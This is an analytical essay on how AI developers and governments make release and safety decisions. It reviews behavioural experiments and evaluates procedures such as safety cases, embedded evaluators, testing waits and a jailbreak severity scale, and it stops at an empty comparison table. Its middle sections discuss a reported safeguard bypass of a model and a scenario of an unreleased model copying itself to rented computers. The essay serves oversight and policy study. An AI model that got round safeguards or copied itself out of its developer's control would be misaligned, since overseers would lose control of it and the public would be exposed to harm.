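Experimenters can test how one circumstance affects a decision, at least a small one, by giving many people the same problem and changing one feature of it. Case records can't show what a developer would have decided if one circumstance had been different. Some of the well-known errors found in experiments look weaker when retested, and one of the most widely taught remedies seems not to work.

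### Racing a competitor

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in which pairs of online volunteers played two companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 units. A company that won or tied could have a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the company's share of unsafe choices, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

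In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent limit, two players who always chose unsafe development would each expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both always chose safe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would be more careful with a limit of 90 per cent than with 60, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play in the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They later added a group with a 10 per cent limit, which played unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

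The result in the title is fragile and comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a model that included the player's first move, and not significant without it (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates were reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

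The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. In the same model, an unsafe move by the rival raised by about 80 per cent the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe play. In a model that allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the figure drops to about a third and could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that competitors copy each other's lapses, and less to the idea that falling behind causes them. It may also understate the problem, because players risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI accident would harm many other people.

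### Sticking with a failing choice

Psychologists use "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to put more into a failing choice because they are responsible for it. This is different from an escalation decision, and the two can conflict, since a manager committed to a failing project may be slow to pass on a warning about it.

The idea comes from Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played managers making investments. Some students chose which part of a company to fund, while others inherited the choice. They all then learned how the investment had turned out and decided how much more to spend. Students who had made a bad first choice committed the most money to it.

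Later tests have been less clear. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists two replications, one with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed replication, Białek and colleagues' *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), 365 participants put more money into projects that looked more promising, as a sensible investor would. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis was fixed in advance, found partial support for Staw's result.

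Executives who approved a model will not necessarily cling to it. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, though the fault was by then obvious to users. The usual advice is to have someone other than the original decision-maker review the choice. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested this advice in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. They found no support for also making failure less risky for the people in charge.

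### Taking a machine's advice

Automation bias, which may have played a part in the Minab strike, has contributed to deaths before. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because the batteries' automated systems misidentified aircraft and crews followed the automated settings by default.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied a similar task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

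Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The measure does not fully support that conclusion, because it counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow an adviser that had supposedly passed extensive tests. The adviser was right in half of the experimental conditions and wrong in the other half. If the conditions were equally common, its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, but participants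 had no way to discover this. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence about who takes AI advice than about who relies on it too much.

Information about the adviser's reliability had little influence. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points. If an organisation gives staff an AI tool with a note about its limits, the note will probably have little effect. Knowledge and experience of AI may have more. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their knowledge and experience increased.

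### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

After American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes, a 2004 law required them to use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to protect analysts from their own biases. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

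In the Fable dispute, officials could have used a table to compare the hypothesis that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities with the hypothesis that it unlocked only what other models could already do. Amazon's finding that Fable could identify software flaws fits both. The table would have drawn attention to the missing evidence, a trial of the same tasks on other models.

The scoring rule can give odd results because it ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it. That hypothesis would lose to a rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction.

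Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, ran a controlled test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had just taken a half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and were told to use it. The others could work as they liked. All had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him. The correct probabilities, on the simplifying assumption that the facts were independent, were 46, 31, 15 and 8 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the written working of the same 50 people, so the two papers count as one test.

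| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Analysts who picked the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

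ACH made analysts much better at recognising which facts were informative, but not at reaching the right answer. Analysts who didn't use it had a lower average error, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). A more serious problem was that analysts neglected the population shares. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and copied the four shares from the page would have had an error of about 0.095, less than half that of the average analyst in either group.

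Only five of the 25 analysts based their conclusion solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires, so a defender of the method could reply that most of them misapplied it. But agencies need to know what happens after ordinary training, which is what these analysts received. It is also fair to object that a problem with exact percentages is better suited to calculation than to a method designed for unclear reports.

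Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to address that objection. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence used phrases such as "highly likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. There were no correct answers to score against, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another. On several measures of consistency, people using ACH did no better than people using no technique.

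Whitesmith found in 2019 that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or stop the order of the evidence from affecting judgements. In a 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, ACH users tended to count two pieces of evidence separately even when one followed completely from the other. The most favourable of these results comes from a 2008 study of only 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among experienced analysts.

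These tests show that a completed table is poor evidence that the conclusion is right, but they don't show that writing down alternatives is useless. Most of them come from an overlapping group of researchers who were sceptical of the method from the start, so a trial designed jointly with its supporters would be valuable.

### Correcting and averaging estimates

Mandel and colleagues made the analysts' estimates much more accurate by adjusting them afterwards. First they made each person's four probabilities add up to 100 per cent with the smallest possible change. Estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, for example, add up to 120, so each loses five points. This cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts, which brought the error down to 0.09, a total reduction of 61 per cent.

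After the first step, the typical analyst's corrected estimates were still less accurate than giving each tribe 25 per cent, which requires no knowledge and would have produced an error of about 0.135. Averaging the analysts' estimates did better than that, but only just matched copying the population shares. Much of the benefit came from cancelling out random error, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' estimates also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some real knowledge to combine. Averaging the estimates of two or three analysts produced most of the improvement.

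Training in probability may also help. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment by Mandel in which analysts estimated the chances of two possibilities and then chose between them. Across eight problems, only 53 per cent consistently chose the possibility they had rated more likely. After brief training in how to update probabilities, 83 per cent did. Their choices became more consistent with their estimates, though consistent choices can still be wrong.

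### Numbers, forecasting practice and imagined failure

Risk assessments can state probabilities as numbers instead of using grades such as "low" and "very low". Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the effect of this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), a set of survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who read assessments with numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read the same assessments in words. This contradicts the common worry that numbers make leaders rash.

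When participants had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was worst. Betts warned that remedies have drawbacks, and this one affects the people writing the assessment, while the people reading it get the benefit. An evaluator who has to give figures therefore needs practice and feedback.

From 2011, American intelligence agencies sponsored a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned many of their volunteers to training or to teams, and both improved accuracy. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Over four years, it improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with untrained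 forecasters.

The scores use the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happens, a 10 per cent better score is equivalent to having said about 71.5 per cent. That gain is small, but it is hard to think of one that takes less effort. Mellers and colleagues put the most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams, and these teams did far better than the rest. Their success came from a combination of talent, motivation and teamwork, so a company can't expect to reproduce it by training its existing staff.

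The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the premortem for evaluating plans. People imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it in 2010 by asking people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. The experiment measured confidence but not results, so it doesn't show whether people were right to trust the plan less. A developer could use the technique to bring out worries like those of the testers who found GPT-4o slightly "off", but it would be of little use if it lowered confidence in good and bad launches equally.

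### Forecasts about AI itself

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on politics and economics, and their record on AI is worse. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that by 2025 an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

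A single miss is weak evidence, because unlikely things do happen. But both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later achieved on several standard benchmarks, and the superforecasters again gave the lower ones. These misses all depend on the same rapid progress, so they are closer to one large mistake than to several independent ones. The habit of assuming that things will change about as slowly as before serves forecasters well in politics, but it may have misled them here.

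Release decisions often depend on expert judgement about what a model, or its next version, will be able to do. If experts tend to underestimate progress, an estimate that a dangerous ability is two years away is a poor reason to delay building safeguards for it. That tendency would also make Anthropic's decision to prepare stronger protection before Claude Opus 4 needed it easier to justify. It wouldn't justify raising every expert estimate of danger by a fixed amount, because the forecasters underestimated test scores, and higher scores don't translate directly into harm.

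### From the experiment to the release decision

Most of these findings come from students, junior analysts and online volunteers who spent minutes or hours on a problem with a clear answer. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and have no special insight that would change the result. That argument is reasonable for their task but doesn't extend to a chief executive deciding whether to sell a model.

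The differences in feedback are larger still, and they mean that nobody can become well calibrated on release decisions through practice alone. A tournament forecaster answers scores of questions and learns within months how most of them turned out. A developer releases a handful of major models a year, and if it holds one back, it never learns what would have happened. If its staff estimate a 1 per cent chance of serious harm from each release, they would need about 300 releases without an incident to be confident that the true rate was no higher (the rule of three). That would take 50 years at six releases a year.

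Experimenters also usually give participants no reason to want a particular answer, whereas an executive has a launch date, a rival and shareholders to think about. Like the players in simulated crises, participants in these studies didn't have to live with the consequences of their judgements. Training that corrects honest mistakes may not improve a judgement that somebody has an interest in getting wrong.

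Averaging estimates should transfer better than most of the remedies, because it reduces random error whoever makes the estimates. But it can't remove an error that everyone shares. If fifty employees of one company have read the same test report and own the same shares, their estimates are likely to be too high or too low together, and so is the average. A few estimates from people with different information and interests may be more useful.

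Some of the smaller questions within a release decision resemble those in forecasting tournaments because they have a date and a definite answer. Examples are whether outside testers will find a universal jailbreak within 30 days, or whether a model will pass a given test by March. A developer that recorded its staff's predictions on such questions would soon know whose judgement to trust on them, but a good record wouldn't show that the same people can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

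## Decision procedures proposed for AI, and the evidence for each

Developers make few release decisions and learn little about what would have happened had they chosen differently, so they can't become good at these decisions through practice alone. Researchers, companies and officials have therefore proposed procedures that settle part of the decision beforehand, require people to explain it, slow it down or bring in outsiders. None of the eight main proposals seems to have been tested in a controlled trial in AI. The evidence comes mostly from other industries and from a few AI cases in which someone tried a version of the procedure.

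### If-then commitments and risk thresholds

Developers make if-then commitments mainly to avoid failing to act on a real danger. A company that has promised to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold will find it harder to talk itself out of them when the model is ready to sell.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm people will tolerate. Risk thresholds directly address possible harm, which is what the public cares about. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year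 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A developer could use such a figure directly by estimating a model's risk, adding safeguards if the estimate is too high, and estimating again. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on an indirect route, in which the developer chooses a tolerable level of risk, works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and makes those its capability thresholds. It then bases most decisions on capability tests, which are easier to carry out than risk estimates.

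An invented example shows why the estimates alone aren't enough to decide on. Suppose a regulator tolerates one additional successful biological attack per thousand years. If ten groups a year seriously attempt one, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. The limit is 0.1 points if one group tries and 0.001 if a hundred do. Nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely, so the same tolerable risk can lead to capability thresholds a hundred times apart. No practical test would detect such small differences anyway, since a trial with 153 novices could not distinguish a large fall in success from a near-tripling.

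A numerical limit also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and want the figures to inform decisions without determining them. They still favor a stated limit because it stops executives from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing the result. They would prefer regulators to set the limit, since doing so involves weighing harm to the public against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

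The record of if-then commitments in AI is mixed. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 worked as intended, but the company later dropped its promise to pause. People can also dispute whether a developer has crossed a threshold, even a numerical one. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' November report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its next system card, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not crossed it.

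### Safety cases

A safety framework covers all of a company's models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. The developer writes the case, a reviewer (ideally an independent one) looks for faults, and a board or regulator decides. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The procedure is meant to reduce misses caused by unexamined assumptions.

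*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In the paper's sketch of a case, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. The scope allows for a year of improvement through better prompting and tools. If progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

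Confirming from experience that a catastrophe has a rate of 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years without one, by the rule of three. A safety case for such a rare event therefore depends on its reasoning, and one bad step can invalidate the conclusion. Stating the case's scope is still useful because it shows when the case no longer applies. For example, OpenAI added always-on agents to Astra less than four weeks after releasing it, so a case that covered only a model responding to prompts would have stopped applying.

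Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s suggested that companies could follow design rules without thinking about the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. The experiments on structured analytic techniques are a reason to take this criticism seriously, since analysts who filled in a table were no better at reaching the right answer. Buhl and colleagues reply that an explicit argument gives reviewers something to challenge, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to make an adequate case for much more dangerous systems.

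Even a sound safety case does little good if the person approving it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more likely because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that look coherent even when nobody understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the decision, the reasons for framing it as they do, the system in its setting, and the argument that it is safe. Decision-makers would have to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

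The decision-maker records the results in a personal statement, along with what they don't understand and whether that matters. They can also record unease that they can't yet justify. GPT-4o's testers felt such unease, and OpenAI gave it little weight in its release process.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that using the method led them to change the system and its safety case. They also devised tests for decision-makers but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has only been well briefed. Demonstrating five abilities in each of four subjects is a lot to ask of a busy chief executive, but one who has no time to understand why a dangerous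 system is safe has a good reason to postpone its release.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After a release, decision-makers often have to judge how serious a newly found flaw is. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale could reduce both false alarms and misses, because a developer and a government would at least describe a finding in the same terms.

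Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

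The scores add up to a level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated level 0. People can raise the calculated level, for example when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

The table below applies the scale to Amazon's finding as an illustration. Neither side has published such scores. The officials' column is reconstructed from press reports of their position, on the assumption that the bypass gave access to Fable's full cyber abilities, as Fox Business reported.

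| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models could do the same | Highest, because it opened abilities that only Mythos-class models have |
| Breadth | Low, since it exposed one kind of routine task | High, since it worked for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Medium, with an easy request but most of the attack left to the user | High, with the model doing most of the work |
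| Discoverability | High, because the request was simple | High, because Amazon found it within two days |
| Level | 0 | High or critical |

Nearly all the disagreement is about capability gain. The two sides agreed that the technique worked, and neither disputed that it was simple. A shared scale would have shown on the first day that they needed a trial on tasks only Mythos 5 could do. It would also have excluded irrelevant questions, such as whether Amodei was at a retreat.

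The scale also shows how both sides could have been partly right. Anthropic's published list of cyber uses puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable should block, so the one demonstration in Amazon's report looks like a failure of the safeguards. The demonstration still scores zero because every other model Anthropic tested could produce it too, so it would give an attacker nothing new.

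Other disagreements would have remained. The draft doesn't set a level at which a government should withdraw a model, and it doesn't address the suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Officials could also have used their discretion to raise the level, for instance by arguing that the bypass was more dangerous in combination with other flaws. Because discretion can only raise the level, the scale protects better against misses than against false alarms.

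The rules for scoring discoverability also need work. A technique so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Amazon's finding fits both descriptions, so one careful scorer could give it the full score and another could give it zero.

Scores also depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. This allows a form of risk creep, because a given jailbreak will keep losing points as public models improve, even if attacks are becoming more common. Anthropic can correctly answer that withdrawing one model prevents no harm if attackers can use another. But this means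 the scale measures the value of restricting a single model and can't show whether the total danger is tolerable.

Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the criterion that can end the scoring is the argument Anthropic had made in its own defence. That is a reason for others to test the scale, but it doesn't make the criterion wrong, since the threshold rule also depends on the loss that a restriction would avoid. The scale has a precedent in the software industry's common system for scoring vulnerabilities, but nobody appears to have checked whether independent teams give the same jailbreak the same score.

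### Planning for crises that nobody has predicted

Governments also have to be ready for dangers that no one has yet described. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was central to Covid-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments are preparing for AI in the same way, by ranking dangers and preparing for the most likely or the worst. Britain's security risk assessment excludes risks more than two years away and those expected less than once in 100,000 years.

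One proposed procedure starts from what a government would need to be able to do. For example, officials could ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tonight, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power that agency would have to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

In this method, a "capability" is an ability of the government, such as containing a deployed model, not of the model itself. Planners first write scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Within each class, they cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios per class. This keeps them from filling the list with whatever danger is in the news. In an earlier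 American planning exercise, for example, 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

The planners then check each capability against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether it has a substitute. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales, then use a decision rule to turn the ratings into priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another favours protection against the worst cases only. The government repeats the exercise when it sees signals it chose in advance, so the plan changes as the danger becomes clearer.

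In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, giving each at most two ratings. Getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds with more raters, governments could begin preparing before they agree on the probabilities, which is also the appeal of robust decision-making. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber crises than for a loss of control. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

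Planning for every scenario can produce a list that no budget could cover, or one full of capabilities that help a little in every scenario but aren't decisive in any. The pilot showed signs of the second problem. When the rule counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues would let governments combine broad capabilities with a short list for the worst cases. They don't hold strongly to any of their rankings, and acknowledge that their scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

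American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have used similar methods for years, which suggests that governments can do the exercise but doesn't show how much it improves their responses. Some of the gaps it would reveal are easy to close. For example, Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare break-in nine days after OpenAI's email arrived, and a list of whom to call would have prevented that delay.

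### Evaluators inside the company

Developers control most of the information the other procedures need. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access, so they can look for dangers the company has missed or has an interest in playing down.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator on the top tier.

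Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are better than those for METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, when the company could redact anything non-public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the assessment was separate from the embedding programme. A good test of the new terms is whether the embedded team can publish the kind of evidence that the company removed in November.

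METR's earlier reviews are fairly good evidence that access helps outsiders find mistakes. In them, METR exposed the weak staff survey behind one of Anthropic's risk arguments and disputed the company's estimate of the acceleration. It is less clear whether the reviews change decisions. Five days after METR's November report, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, but McCandlish had already said the company was preparing its own analysis.

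Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem with a single incident and relied on an AI model for much of the reading. A small team can still be useful if it chooses what to examine without warning, because staff then can't predict which decision it will pick.

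Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Its other large partner, the consultancy Accenture, is probably too big to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it might lose money by reporting something alarming. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

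### Government testing before release

An evaluator invited by a company can warn the public but cannot stop a release. The executive order of 2 June 2026, on promoting AI innovation and security, gave the US government a larger role in testing before release. Anthropic was already cooperating with federal testers, and after the Fable dispute it promised to cooperate more. When a model advances abilities that matter to national security, Anthropic will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help them test both. The company will also report significant jailbreaks and take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the order created.

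Fable 5 is a discouraging example of such testing. Before the launch, according to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Amazon then found a narrow bypass within two days. These results are consistent, because failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out narrow ones. But the US government, which had taken part in the tests, still withdrew the model three days after its release. Even after the tests, officials and Anthropic didn't agree on how much a narrow bypass would matter.

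The US government's testing institute had stopped publishing its research by November, so the public has little way of knowing which models it has tested since October or whether the results changed any release.

Developers worry mostly about losing time. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of a model's training expense in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a four-week test uses up a fifth of it. A rule that applied to every developer would also delay competing models, so developers would regain much of the lost time later. The rule wouldn't delay foreign or open-weight models that don't go through the test.

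David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the Fable order, has mocked Amodei's ideas on regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to America's driving-licence offices, which are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both could be right, since the effect depends on whether the testers have enough staff to work quickly. The American institute's budget of $10 million a year suggests it may have too few.

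### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

Testing before release doesn't cover models that a company uses only in its own research. Anthropic has therefore introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

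The 14-day wait should reduce misses by leaving time to discover a fault before the model influences its successor. It is far longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before wide internal use. But the wait achieves little unless testers use the time and somebody can extend it when they find a problem.

Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so how much the wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the new model would let them work 25 per cent faster. A 14-day wait would then set them back about 3 days, and a 90-day wait 18 days. If the new model made them five times as fast, the delays would be about 11 and 72 days. The rule therefore slows a developer little when progress is gradual and a lot when a new model is much better than the last, which is when extra testing is most valuable.

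According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. METR also saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. If METR is right, a waiting period introduced now would be in place before AI can do most of the research alone.

There is no direct evidence yet that waiting periods work, and Anthropic calls its own an experiment. The closest evidence comes from its decision to delay pretraining, which Amodei says helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It is hard to tell how much the extra time contributed without knowing how serious the issues were or how many the company would have found anyway.

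Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the wait, and that the company decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. That boundary is hard to draw because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Embedded evaluators could at least check who used a new model in its first two weeks and for what. Under a law, someone outside the company would also define the boundary. CyberScoop reports that Amodei has suggested letting the federal testing institute determine when a pause in training is warranted. He prefers such pauses to limits on computing power because they reward developers for building better safeguards.

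### Channels for sharing warnings

A developer that finds a problem can also help others look for the same one. A warning channel sets in advance who should be told, how soon and by what route. The aim is to keep people from missing a danger they haven't heard about or raising a false alarm when they have heard only a rumour.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who also pause related work. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Pausing together would address the objection that a company that pauses alone falls behind. However, one false alarm could stop related work across the industry, and a company that suspected its rivals of secretly continuing would have a strong reason to do the same.

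Passing on a warning is much easier, and the incidents of 2026 are good evidence for doing so. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the searches that uncovered four other break-ins. In the Medicare case, an agreed contact and deadline could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to warn the agency.

Between states, the greater danger is a false alarm that leads to retaliation. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the United States could explain the accident before China treated it as an attack. Axios reported at the time that the two governments were due to hold a further exchange on AI by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his essay of 30 November but did not mention any message sent over it.

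A government can also lie over a hotline, or stay silent because admitting an accident would reveal how advanced its systems are. The receiving government would have to check any message against its own intelligence, though even a false message may help its analysts decide where to look. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. This suggests that rivals will use a channel when both fear a misunderstanding. The precedent is less reassuring for AI incidents, because the government responsible may not know that anything has happened until a company tells it.

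### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Error it targets | Strength of evidence | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
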